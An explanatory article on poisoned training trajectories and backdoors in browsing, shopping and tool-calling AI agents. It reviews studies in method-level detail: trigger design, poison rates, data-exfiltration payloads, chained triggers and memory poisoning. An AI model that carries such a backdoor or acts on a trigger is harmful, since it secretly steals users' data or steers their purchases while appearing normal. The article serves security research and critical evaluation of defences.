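# Poisoned training data and backdoors in AI agents that browse, call tools and operate computers

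## How agents are trained on recorded trajectories, and what a backdoor in them is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads an observation, such as a web page, a file, a screenshot or the output of a tool, then chooses an action and reads the resulting observation. A language model can only write text, so a program called the harness assembles what the model reads, lists the available tools and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Companies use these agents to browse websites, serve customers, write software and operate desktop computers.

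Developers often train an agent by fine-tuning a model, which means continuing its training, on recordings of earlier attempts at similar tasks. These recordings come from many people, and someone who adds altered ones may teach the agent to behave normally on ordinary inputs but take an action the attacker has chosen whenever a particular signal appears. Security researchers call this hidden behavior a backdoor, the signal its trigger and the action its payload. Backdoors were studied earlier in image classifiers and chatbots, but a backdoored chatbot can only write bad text, while an agent can also make tool calls. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness executes these calls with privileges that are often the user's own.

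### A keyboard exchange, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. Its retail half simulates an online shop with 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the shop's written rules. For example, it may exchange items only from an order that has arrived, and only once per order. The following example condenses part of one recorded attempt and adds reasoning for illustration.

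| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer wants to exchange a keyboard and gives a name and postcode | The rules require an identity check | Look up the account |
| 2 | The account number | The order must have arrived | Fetch the order |
| 3 | The order record: delivered, one keyboard with linear switches | The customer wants clicky switches | Fetch the keyboard's variants |
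| 4 | A list of variants, with one suitable model in stock | The rules require the customer's consent | Describe the model and ask for confirmation |
| 5 | The customer agrees | All conditions hold | Submit the exchange |
| 6 | The order now has the status "exchange requested" | Nothing remains to do | Inform the customer and stop |

The whole record is a trajectory. In symbols, with $x$ for the shop's rules and the tool descriptions, and $o_t$, $r_t$ and $a_t$ for the observation, reasoning and action at step $t$, it is

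$$(x,\; o_1, r_1, a_1,\; o_2, r_2, a_2,\; \dots,\; o_T, r_T, a_T).$$

At each step, the model receives a history $h_t$, which contains everything up to and including the latest observation. Its weights $\theta$ turn that history into probabilities for what to write next, $\pi_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid h_t)$. This mapping from histories to actions is the agent's policy.

### Who makes the recordings

Some trajectories come from people. Mind2Web is a dataset of about 1,000 human demonstrations on real websites. Meta tried to collect trajectories from its own staff by installing software that captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, which cites Reuters. It later suspended the programme after protests and an internal data leak, according to Business Standard's *Meta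 tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly let a strong model, the teacher, attempt the tasks and then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on what the teacher did. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to invent tasks on six self-hosted websites, attempt them and judge the attempts. The 2,322 trajectories that passed became 16,353 training examples, one for each pair of observation and action. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000 command-line trajectories from the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2.

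A developer can also get recordings from outside. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes how start-ups now pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models, and public repositories offer ready-made datasets for download. In *Agent Data Protocol*, Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025) converted 13 existing datasets into one format and released the resulting 1.3 million trajectories, more than a million of which come from a single synthetic dataset. Their pipeline automatically checks, among other things, that tool calls have the right format, that most calls come with a written thought and that the conversation ends properly. A malicious call with correct syntax would pass these checks.

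### What fine-tuning takes from a recording

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the agent's side of each trajectory. A training program feeds it the recording, looks up the probability it gave to each word or word-fragment the recorded agent wrote, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The quantity it pushes down, the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid h_t).$$

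The observations appear in this formula only as part of $h_t$, which the model conditions on, so the model is not trained to predict them. Developers call this loss masking. At step 3 of the keyboard exchange, the model is trained to ask for the variants after reading the order, but not to write the order record.

Training usually leaves observations out of the loss because the environment supplies them, so a deployed agent never has to write them. The same convention holds in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the rule of thumb for reinforcement learning that training should cover only what the model itself chose to write. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that query databases, adds that a model trained on returned rows would be rewarded for memorising the database. But this is only a convention, and Zhang and colleagues,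 whose corpus is about 45% observations, tried including them in the loss. After SFT, a 4-billion-parameter model solved nearly the same share of a set of command-line tasks at the first attempt either way, 4.4% with observations in the loss and 4.5% without. After identical reinforcement learning, the figures were 7.2% and 5.6%, though at 8 billion parameters the version trained without observations kept its lead on first attempts.

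Masking does not protect against poisoned observations, because the model still reads them. *ACC* (2026), which presents a method for training on long contexts, describes masked tool results as receiving training signal only indirectly, through the words the agent writes afterwards. This indirect signal is enough to train a backdoor. If certain words in an observation predict the next action, the model lowers its loss by learning to use them, just as it learns to check an order's status before submitting an exchange.

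### The same recording, poisoned

An attacker who wants customers' details could leave five of the six steps alone and alter step 3.

| Version | Observation 3 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The order record | Fetch the keyboard's variants |
| Poisoned | The same record, with the trigger in a free-text field | Fetch the variants, and send the customer's details to an outside server |

The customer still gets the keyboard. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this general kind of data theft as the payload in experiments on τ-bench and WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing web agents. Other attacks rewrite the reasoning too.

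During SFT the poisoned copy raises the probability of the outbound call after a history that contains the trigger. The clean trajectories, which are far more numerous, raise the probability of ordinary actions after histories that do not. A model can fit both sets by making its behaviour depend on the trigger, and Boisvert and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a policy with a switch in it:

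$$
\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if the trigger is in } o,\\ \pi^{\star}(o) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the weights after fine-tuning, $\pi^{\star}$ for the behaviour the developer wanted and $\pi^{\dagger}$ for the malicious behaviour. The formula is idealised, because a neural network contains no literal "if", only probabilities that change with its input. A real backdoor therefore sometimes fails to activate when the trigger is present, and sometimes activates without it.

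A trigger "in $o$" can be more than a fixed string. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists topics, long text templates and cues in another language among the triggers that researchers have used, and treats a trigger as any pattern on which the bad behaviour depends. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) separates triggers in the user's request from triggers in an observation that the environment returns midway through the task, such as a brand name among ordinary search results. In that example, a shopper with an innocent request can set off the backdoor without knowing that it exists.

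The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a sample and how many there are. In the τ-bench experiments of Boisvert and colleagues, a sample is a whole trajectory, so 1% of their 4,000 clean samples would be 40 conversations. In their WebArena experiments, a sample is a single step, and 1% is about 450 steps.

### Attack success, false triggers and task success

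Three rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials in which the agent performs the payload. The false-trigger rate (FTR) is the share of trigger-free trials in which the agent performs it anyway. The task success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly.

Suppose an investigator runs each of a developer's 200 test tasks twice, once with the trigger and once without. The numbers below are invented, and task success refers to the runs without the trigger.

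| Fine-tuned model | ASR | FTR | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0% | 0% | 44% (88 tasks) |
| Poisoned, version A | 95% (190 runs) | 0% | 43.5% (87 tasks) |
| Poisoned, version B | 95% (190 runs) | 20% (40 runs) | 43% (86 tasks) |
| Poisoned, version C | 95% (190 runs) | 0% | 25% (50 tasks) |

Only version A serves the attacker. Version B sends data to an unfamiliar server in one ordinary conversation out of five, and somebody will notice the traffic. Version C never misfires, but a developer who compares it with the clean model will reject it. A high ASR matters because the attacker cannot intervene later. Syros and colleagues study an attacker who publishes a finished model. This attacker chooses neither the victim nor the harness and has to rely on the trigger working when it eventually appears.

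The false-trigger rate (FTR) has to be very near zero, because an agent that handles 10,000 ordinary conversations a day with an FTR of 0.5% would send 50 unexplained messages daily. Small tests cannot rule out such a rate. Zero misfires in 200 independent runs are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 1.5%. Studies also differ in what they measure. Boisvert and colleagues measure attack success and task success, while Syros and colleagues formally define the FTR and use it as the measure of stealth.

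Attack success rates (ASR) from different studies are not directly comparable because each study has its own scoring rule. Boisvert and colleagues count a success only if the agent makes the malicious call with the attacker's address in it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports 92.7% for one of its triggers on Pass@32, which usually counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce that figure.

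Measuring task success can also miss data theft. Yao and colleagues score a conversation by comparing the shop's database at the end with the one correct final state and by checking that the agent told the customer what the task required. This catches mistakes like the one in the original of the keyboard conversation, where the customer also wanted to exchange a thermostat but the agent used up the order's single permitted exchange on the keyboard. But copying a customer's address to an outside server changes nothing in the database and removes nothing from the replies, so it would not affect the score.

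### Where an attacker gets in

Boisvert and colleagues distinguish three points where a backdoor can enter, and in the keyboard example each has a plausible culprit. The most direct is the dataset. A supplier of customer-service recordings includes some with the altered step 3, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. The supplier needs no access to the model or the training run, but must know the format of the shop's tool calls, because a harness rejects calls it cannot parse.

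A backdoor can also come from a downloaded base model. An attacker trains the backdoor into a model and publishes the weights, and a developer then fine-tunes that model on clean recordings. Later training may erase the inherited backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

An attacker who cannot directly change the training data or the weights can still poison the data through the environment where a teacher collects its trajectories. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and when the teacher follows them, the recorded trajectory contains the malicious action.

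To these three possibilities, Li and colleagues add adapters, which are small files of extra weights that users download and merge into a model, and commercial services that fine-tune a model on whatever data a customer uploads. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines poison in the huge text collections from which a model first learns language. The poison made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

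### Prompt injection and poisoned memories

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads. If the free-text field in the order record told the agent to forward the customer's details, that would be an injection, and any model might follow it. A backdoor trigger can be a harmless phrase that contains no instruction. An unpoisoned model would ignore the phrase, because the link between it and the payload is in the poisoned model's weights. Deleting the injected text ends that attack permanently, but deleting one occurrence of a trigger leaves the backdoor in the model, and the next occurrence can activate it.

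Poisoned collection environments turn a prompt injection into a backdoor, because fine-tuning stores in the student model's weights the behavior that the injection caused in the teacher model. Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning on contaminated recordings raised the injection's success rate against the student from 17% to 100% on τ-bench tasks and from 41% to 91.65% on WebArena tasks. The trigger was the injection text itself, including its instruction. The results therefore show that the student became much more likely to follow one particular injection, which is weaker evidence of a backdoor than a response to a meaningless trigger would be.

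Agents can also carry something harmful from one task to the next without any change to the model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an agent retains by where it is kept: in the model's weights, in reusable objects such as memories and saved skills, or in the harness. An attack called AgentPoison works on the memories. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how the attacker puts malicious examples into an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base and designs a trigger that makes the agent retrieve them. The survey calls this a backdoor too, and the agent can likewise behave normally until the trigger appears. Clearing the memory store removes the poisoned examples, but it doesn't remove a backdoor trained into the weights, which stays with the model even in a new harness with an empty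 memory.

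## Text triggers in shopping pages, web pages and shell tasks

Research on backdoors in language-model agents began with two papers from 2024, and later work such as *AGENTQ* (2026) still traces the field to them. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into agents that type shell commands, click through websites and shop online. Yang and colleagues classified attacks by where the trigger appears and which steps the attacker alters, and measured how attack success grows with the number of poisoned trajectories. The models in both papers had at most 13 billion parameters and are long superseded, so the percentages below are poor predictions for a current agent. Later studies do reuse the experimental designs.

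Both teams took their clean data from AgentInstruct, a collection of 1,866 trajectories for six kinds of task. Of these, 351 come from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent reads a customer's request and can only search or click until it buys something.

### Shell commands, web pages and a shop

Wang and colleagues distinguish active attacks from passive ones. In an active attack, the attacker can talk to the deployed agent and puts the trigger in the request. In a passive attack, the attacker has no access to the agent and puts the trigger somewhere the agent will read it.

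In their shell task, the active case, the agent manages files and user accounts on a Linux machine, and the trigger is a short phrase added to an ordinary request. In their printed example, the user asks how many files a directory contains. In the poisoned trajectory, the agent first downloads and runs a malicious program, then counts the files and answers. The agent openly mentions detecting a trigger in its recorded reasoning, so anyone who read this trajectory would notice something wrong. The experiment tests whether a model learns the link between trigger and payload, not whether the data would get past a careful reader.

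The other two cases are passive, meaning the attacker only has to publish a page or a listing and wait for a customer's task to lead the agent there. In the web navigation case, which uses tasks from Mind2Web, the attacker puts an invisible button in a page's code and the agent clicks it. In the shopping case, the attacker lists a particular product, and an agent that comes across the listing buys the product.

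In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues poisoned half of the training data for each task and fine-tuned three models with AdaLoRA and QLoRA, which train only a small set of additional weights. The attack success rate (ASR) was 85 to 100% on shell tasks, 91.4 to 100% on web navigation and 94.4 to 100% on shopping. The same models scored 0% before the attack, and the poisoned models never performed the payload on inputs without the trigger. But the test sets were only a tenth of each dataset, or about 35 tasks for WebShop. If those trials were independent, zero misfires would be compatible with an underlying misfire rate of about 8%.

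A poison rate of 50% is also very high. Wang and colleagues stress that they needed no more than 500 poisoned samples, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review, cautions that these samples made up half of the task data, so the result should not be read as a tiny contamination of a large corpus. How much this matters depends on the attacker. Wang and colleagues imagine one who trains the model and publishes the weights, and who can therefore choose any poison rate, unlike someone who contributes a few files to a developer's dataset.

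They also tested lower poison rates on the smallest model, ChatGLM3-6B. With AdaLoRA, the attack success rate (ASR) on shell tasks fell from 85% to 70% and then to 35% as the stated poison rate went from 100% to 60% to 20%. The ASR on shopping tasks fell only to 86.1%, and on web navigation it stayed above 90%. With QLoRA, the ASR stayed at or above 97.2% for every task and poison rate. At these rates, the fine-tuning method affected the ASR more than the amount of poison did.

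The poison rates are uncertain. Wang and colleagues give identical figures for 100% poison and for the main experiment, which used 50% according to the text, and they do not explain the mismatch. If "100%" means all of the poisoned half, then "20%" would be a tenth of the training data. Wang and colleagues also found that the backdoors survived further fine-tuning on clean data.

### The Query-Attack and the Observation-Attack

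Yang and colleagues describe the attacks more formally. Let $q$ be the user's request and $u_t = (r_t, a_t)$ the agent's reasoning and action at step $t$. If we omit the observations between steps, a clean trajectory is $(q, u_1, \dots, u_N)$. A hat marks anything the attacker has altered.

In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the request and the agent's behaviour changes from step $j+1$ onwards:

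$$(\hat q,\; u_1, \dots, u_j,\; \hat u_{j+1}, \dots, \hat u_N), \qquad j \ge 0.$$

If $j = 0$, the attacker determines the agent's first action. For example, a shopping agent asked for sneakers might start by searching for a single brand. If $j$ is larger, the agent begins normally. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to delete one file, which correctly lists the directory but then deletes everything in it.

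In an Observation-Attack, the request stays as the user wrote it. The trigger is in $o_{j+1}$, the observation that the agent reads just before it goes wrong:

$$(q,\; u_1, \dots, u_j,\; \hat u_{j+1}, \dots, \hat u_N), \qquad \text{trigger in } o_{j+1}, \quad j \ge 1.$$

Here $j$ must be at least 1, because the environment returns nothing until the agent has acted once.

In both cases, training raises the probability of the whole altered trajectory:

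$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\prod_{t=1}^{j} \pi_\theta(u_t \mid h_t)\prod_{t=j+1}^{N} \pi_\theta(\hat u_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

The two products cover the ordinary and malicious steps, respectively. Once the trigger has appeared, it is part of the history $h_t$. For a single trajectory, the negative logarithm of this expression is the standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, so a developer who trains on the altered records in the usual way carries out the optimisation for the attacker.

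Yang and colleagues add a third form, the Thought-Attack, which changes intermediate steps but leaves the final answer correct.

### A preference for one brand

Yang and colleagues compared the two attacks by teaching a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to favour Adidas when customers wanted sneakers. In the Query-Attack, the word "sneakers" in the request was the trigger. The agent added "Adidas" to its first search and chose only from Adidas products. In the Observation-Attack, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas sneakers if they appeared in the results, even when another product suited the customer better.

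GPT-4 produced the poisoned trajectories by shopping in WebShop with an added instruction to favour the brand. The researchers kept only those that showed the intended behaviour and scored above 0.6 on WebShop's reward, which measures how well a purchase fits the request. The poisoned examples were therefore reasonably good purchases, and a developer filtering at the same threshold would have kept them all.

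Each attack used up to 50 poisoned trajectories and 100 test requests. Yang and colleagues report the poison rate both as a share of all the training data and as a share of the WebShop part alone.

| Poisoned trajectories | Share of all training data | Share of WebShop data | ASR, trigger in request | ASR, trigger in search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
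| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The 9% in the first row comes from a model that never saw poisoned data. A second clean model, trained with 50 extra benign trajectories, scored 7%. Clean models sometimes choose Adidas shoes, even though the researchers tried to pick test requests for which they would buy something else. The backdoor therefore adds about 70 percentage points at 50 trajectories, and the 17% at five trajectories is barely distinguishable from the baseline on a test of 100 requests. The Query-Attack doesn't have this problem, because clean agents never put the brand name into their first search unprompted.

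Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent learns a trigger in an observation less easily than one in a request, but they do not test why. A likely explanation is that the Observation-Attack sets a harder task. In the Query-Attack, the model has to learn one small change to its first search. The shop then returns mostly the attacker's brand, so the model has little left to learn for the later steps. In the Observation-Attack, the model has to pick out a brand name in a long page of products and give it more weight than size, colour and price. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the trigger's position, because the two attacks also differ in their payloads and test requests.

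Clean data can also weaken the backdoor. A clean trajectory in which Adidas products appear and the agent buys another brand teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened when they widened the trigger from sneakers to shirts, boots and other goods the brand sells, because some clean trajectories contained the same product words and ended with a different purchase. With 50 poisoned trajectories, the ASR in this test was 68% for the Query-Attack and 61% for the Observation-Attack.

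Diluting the poison with unrelated data had less effect. When Yang and colleagues added about 3,800 general chat conversations, the 50 poisoned trajectories made up 0.9% of the training data but 12.5% of the WebShop part. The Query-Attack still succeeded 99% of the time. The Observation-Attack's success rate fell from 78% to 64%, although the researchers write that the larger dataset barely affected the attacks.

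### What the developer and the customer would notice

A developer who only counted completed purchases would have seen nothing wrong. On sneaker requests, the models trained with 50 poisoned trajectories completed 94% of purchases in the Query-Attack and 89% in the Observation-Attack, against 86% for the clean model. But they served customers worse, because they ignored better products or wasted steps on shoes that did not come in the right size. The average reward on these requests fell from 65.4 to 48.3 in the Query-Attack and from 64.5 to 40.0 in the Observation-Attack. On requests for other goods, the reward did not fall. A developer could therefore measure the damage only by scoring sneaker requests separately, which they have no particular reason to do.

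The backdoor occasionally activated on the wrong request. Yang and colleagues ran the models from the Query-Attack on 200 requests that did not mention sneakers. Clean models never bought Adidas products, while the poisoned ones did so in 0.5 to 1% of cases (one or two purchases), always after a request for "shoes". The researchers suspect that the model represents "shoes" and "sneakers" similarly. A customer who asks for shoes and gets Adidas shoes is unlikely to suspect anything, but the same error with a payload that deleted files would be much more likely to expose the attack.

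### Newer models

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, ran a closely related attack on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model. Whenever a customer asked for any kind of sneaker, the agent was supposed to buy a specific $690 one. Each training set had 202 WebShop trajectories, two of them poisoned. The researchers drew 750 random pairs from a pool of 200 poisoned trajectories and trained a separate model with each pair. The average attack success rate was 8.5% and the median was zero, but the best random pair reached 84%. They then trained a text model on these results to predict which pairs would work, and the best pair it selected reached 91%.

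This confirms that a word in the request can still act as a trigger in a much later model. It also makes the table above look less reliable, because Yang and colleagues report only one figure for each number of poisoned trajectories, and Muhamed and colleagues show that two sets of the same size can give completely different results. The Observation-Attack figures stay flat between 10 and 30 trajectories and then jump by 28 points, which may depend as much on which trajectories the researchers added as on how many.

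*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of only about 7 to 27% for an attack it calls BadAgent on five large open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. Feng, Li and colleagues altered the output of the agent's planning stage while it was running, rather than fine-tuning the models on poisoned trajectories. This leaves the weights unchanged, so their figures do not show that newer models resist the original attack.

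### A chain of triggers

The attacks described so far each use a single trigger. In longer tasks, an attacker may want to steer several actions in a row, and *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor that does this. The attacker in this paper is a service provider who controls the training data and process and offers the finished agent to customers.

The payload makes the agent buy the most expensive item in WebShop, whatever the customer wanted. The first trigger is a rare string in the request. To find the later ones, the attacker explores the shop in advance, records how to reach the target product, and picks distinctive words from the pages along the way. The first malicious action then leads to a page that contains the second trigger, and the second action leads to a page with the third. The attacker has to plant only the first trigger, because the others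 are already on the shop's pages.

At each step, the agent is meant to follow this rule:

$$
\text{next action} = \begin{cases}
\text{malicious action } k & \text{if trigger } k \text{ is present and triggers } 1,\dots,k-1 \text{ came before it in order},\\
\text{go back} & \text{if some trigger has appeared but the chain is broken},\\
\text{normal action} & \text{if no trigger has appeared.}
\end{cases}
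$$

Qiu and colleagues teach it with three kinds of poisoned data, which they mix with clean steps from expert trajectories.

| Poisoned data | What the model reads | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete chain | All triggers so far, in the right order | Take the next malicious action |
| Interrupted chain | The right triggers so far, but the next one is missing | Go back |
| Wrong order | A later trigger without an earlier one | Go back |

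Each sample here is a single step. The mixing ratios that Qiu and colleagues give for the text models imply that roughly 20% of the samples trained the agent to take a malicious action and another 9% trained it to go back. That is far more poisoned data than Yang and colleagues used, but this attacker also runs the training and so doesn't need to hide the data from anyone.

On 393 test trajectories, four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each had an average ASR of 97% to 100% over the three steps. The false-trigger rate (FTR), measured here on trajectories with none or only some of the triggers, was close to zero, with a maximum of 4% for AgentLM-7B when only the third trigger was present.

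The averages slightly overstate the attack's success, because a purchase needs all three steps to succeed. Llama 3.1 8B reached 99%, 98% and 95% on the individual steps. If failures at different steps were independent, it would complete about 92% of chains. This model was also less reliable at going back. When the second of the three triggers was missing, it went back in only 57% of cases, although it did not continue the malicious sequence either.

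The attack also worked with other triggers. Qiu and colleagues replaced the rare string with a common English word and changed the target to one brand's products. The ASR stayed at 100% and the measured FTR was zero. A variant with a different rare string, aimed at products in a certain price range, had an average FTR of 2%. An ordinary word is more useful to an attacker because it doesn't look suspicious in a request, but customers will also type it by accident, which would set off the first malicious action.

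To test agents that read screenshots, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on an image-based version of WebShop. The results are harder to interpret because the paper's figures conflict. Its summary gives an ASR of 100% at all three steps, while the detailed breakdown gives 99%, 100% and 75%. In the breakdown, the model also went back in only 26% of cases when it saw the third trigger alone. The chain carries over to images, but it is unclear how reliably it completes the last step.

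### Whether a sturdier agent hides the backdoor better

Qiu and colleagues compared every backdoored model with the same base model fine-tuned on the clean data alone. Some of the backdoored agents were better at shopping than the clean ones and coped better with faulty observations. In one test of faulty observations, the agent's first observation was empty. In the other, the shop returned an unrelated observation in roughly 30% of runs.

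| Model | Normal shop, clean twin → backdoored | Empty first observation | Random observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 56% → 68% | 59% → 61% | 39% → 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 78% → 80% | 55% → 78% | 55% → 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 3% | 0% → 0% | 4% → 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 10% | 22% → 10% | 8% → 7% |

The researchers attribute the gains to the poisoned data with broken chains. Expert trajectories run smoothly from the request to the purchase, so a model trained only on them has few examples of what to do when it reaches an unexpected page. The broken chains teach the agent to go back when something is missing, so it can also recover from an empty or irrelevant page.

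If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from practice in recovering from errors, not from the malicious purchases. A developer could then get the same benefit by adding similar recovery examples without triggers. Qiu and colleagues did not train a model this way, so their experiment cannot show that the backdoor itself makes an agent more robust.

The gains are also narrower than the paper's title suggests ("paradoxically enhances agentic robustness"). Only AgentLM and AgentEvol, which had already been trained on WebShop, improved on their clean twins. AgentLM's gain in the normal shop is convincing. Of 200 tasks, the backdoored model completed 28 that its clean twin failed, and the twin completed 4 that the backdoored model failed. The test with random observations is much weaker evidence. In runs where a random observation occurred, the clean twins completed no tasks, and the backdoored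 versions completed 1.8% (AgentLM) and 8.8% (AgentEvol). Most of AgentLM's gain in that test came from runs without a random observation. When the empty observation came in the third round instead of the first, the backdoored AgentLM completed 3% of tasks and its clean twin 7%.

Neither test used advertisements or other tempting content, which is what "distraction" usually means for a web agent. The researchers measured only how often the vision-language model went back after a broken chain, with no clean counterpart for comparison.

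The added robustness could help conceal the backdoor. A customer who downloads a finished agent has no version trained on clean data to compare it with, and sees only that it does better than the original model. AgentLM's task success in the normal shop rose from 38% before this training to 68% with the backdoor, an improvement that would attract users and might reassure them. The Llama and Qwen backdoors worked almost perfectly, but those agents completed only 3% and 10% of ordinary tasks, respectively, so nobody would deploy them as shopping assistants.

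Even for AgentLM, the higher score helps the attacker spread the model more than it helps hide the payload. A backdoor already passes an ordinary benchmark if it leaves task success unchanged, as the brand preference did on requests for other goods. The higher score also doesn't make the backdoor harder to catch by inspecting the agent's actions. The chain of triggers hides the backdoor only partly, because the first malicious action depends on the first trigger alone. A tester who happened to include that trigger in a request would see the agent look for the wrong product, even if the later triggers never appeared.

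## Backdoors that leave the final answer correct

An attacker gains little from a backdoored chatbot that still answers correctly. But an agent's tool calls have effects whatever the agent tells the user afterwards, so an attacker can change the steps an agent takes and leave the final result correct. Users in the attacks below get what they asked for, unlike the customers in the sneaker experiments, who ended up with a worse purchase, which a developer could in principle measure.

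### Steering an agent to one translation service

The Thought-Attack of Yang and colleagues is the earliest version of this idea for agents. In the notation of the previous section, the poisoned trajectory is

$$(q,\; \hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_{N-1},\; u_N),$$

with an ordinary request $q$, altered reasoning and actions in the middle, and the correct final answer $u_N$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\prod_{t=1}^{N-1}\pi_\theta(\hat u_t \mid \hat h_t)\cdot\pi_\theta(u_N \mid \hat h_N)\right].$$

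The history $h$ also has a hat because a different action leads to a different observation, even though the attacker edits no observations. The formula shows every step before the last as altered to keep the notation simple, but one altered step is enough. The name is slightly misleading because the harm comes from the actions rather than the thoughts.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on ToolBench, a large collection of trajectories, which are recordings of an agent carrying out requests by calling online services. Three of these services handle most translations, and the researchers wanted the agent to always use one of them, Translate_v3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 4,000 trajectories for other tasks and 80 for translation, and varied the share of the 80 that used Translate_v3. At 50%, 40 trajectories used it and 20 used each of the other two services.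 At 100%, all 80 used it, which is about 2% of the whole training set.

The test consisted of 100 new translation requests and can be scored in two ways. Under the strict rule, the attack succeeds only if the agent calls Translate_v3 and no other translation service, while the loose rule requires just one call to Translate_v3. If the agent gets an error from Translate_v3 and switches to a rival, the attack succeeds only under the loose rule. A company that wants more business would care about the strict rule, but the loose rule is enough for an eavesdropper, who needs to receive the text only once.

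The training steered the agent toward Translate_v3, but the agent still completed translations and unrelated tasks about as often as the clean agent did. The comparison slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the clean agent's training data contained no calls to Translate_v3. A model trained on an even mix would presumably have chosen that service about a third of the time anyway.

The 80 trajectories are existing ToolBench recordings of legitimate services, and the attacker only chooses which ones to include. A reviewer could read each one without finding a fault, and a filter that keeps only successful trajectories would keep them all. The bias comes entirely from the proportions, and there is no obvious point between an even split and 80 out of 80 at which the data becomes poisoned. The attack doesn't need an unusual trigger, since any translation request will do. Yang and colleagues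 suggest that developers could use the same technique to build agents that follow a customer's preferences. Whether the technique counts as an attack depends on who runs the service and whether the user agreed to its use.

### Sending out what the agent remembers

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used the same principle to steal personal information, a more harmful payload than a preference for one translator. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it as a specialist assistant, and runs a server that poses as a documentation search service. The victim downloads the model and gives it two common tools, web access and a memory that stores details from earlier conversations, such as the user's name and location.

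The triggers are made of ordinary words. For each of three subjects (livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and AI coursework), Zhang and Pei looked for terms that tend to occur together and are much more frequent in texts on the subject than on the web at large. A trigger is a set of one to five such terms, and it is present when all of them appear anywhere in the question, so a question about a parent's dementia medicine can contain one. Zhang and Pei call these triggers semantic, although the definition depends on words rather than meanings.

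The triggered agent first calls the memory tool, as a helpful assistant might to personalise its answer. It then sends a web request to the attacker's server with the stored details encoded in the URL, and can run a genuine search in the same step. Finally, it answers the question.

For each subject, GPT-5 wrote 2,500 training samples for each of 50 triggers, or 125,000 triggered samples. This is far more than the 50 trajectories used to create the brand preference, but this attacker trains the model and doesn't need to keep the number small. Zhang and Pei also mixed in clean samples but don't say how many, so the poison rate is unknown.

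Zhang and Pei trained three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Nemo 12B and gpt-oss-20b) and tested each configuration on 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 without it. The ranges below cover all three models, and the ranges for attack success also cover all three subjects.

| Terms in the trigger | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
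| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

The false-trigger rate (FTR) is probably lower than it would be in real use. The trigger-free questions came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and few of them are likely to concern streaming software or dementia. People who download a specialist assistant will mostly ask about its speciality, and those questions are the closest to the triggers, as "shoes" was to "sneakers".

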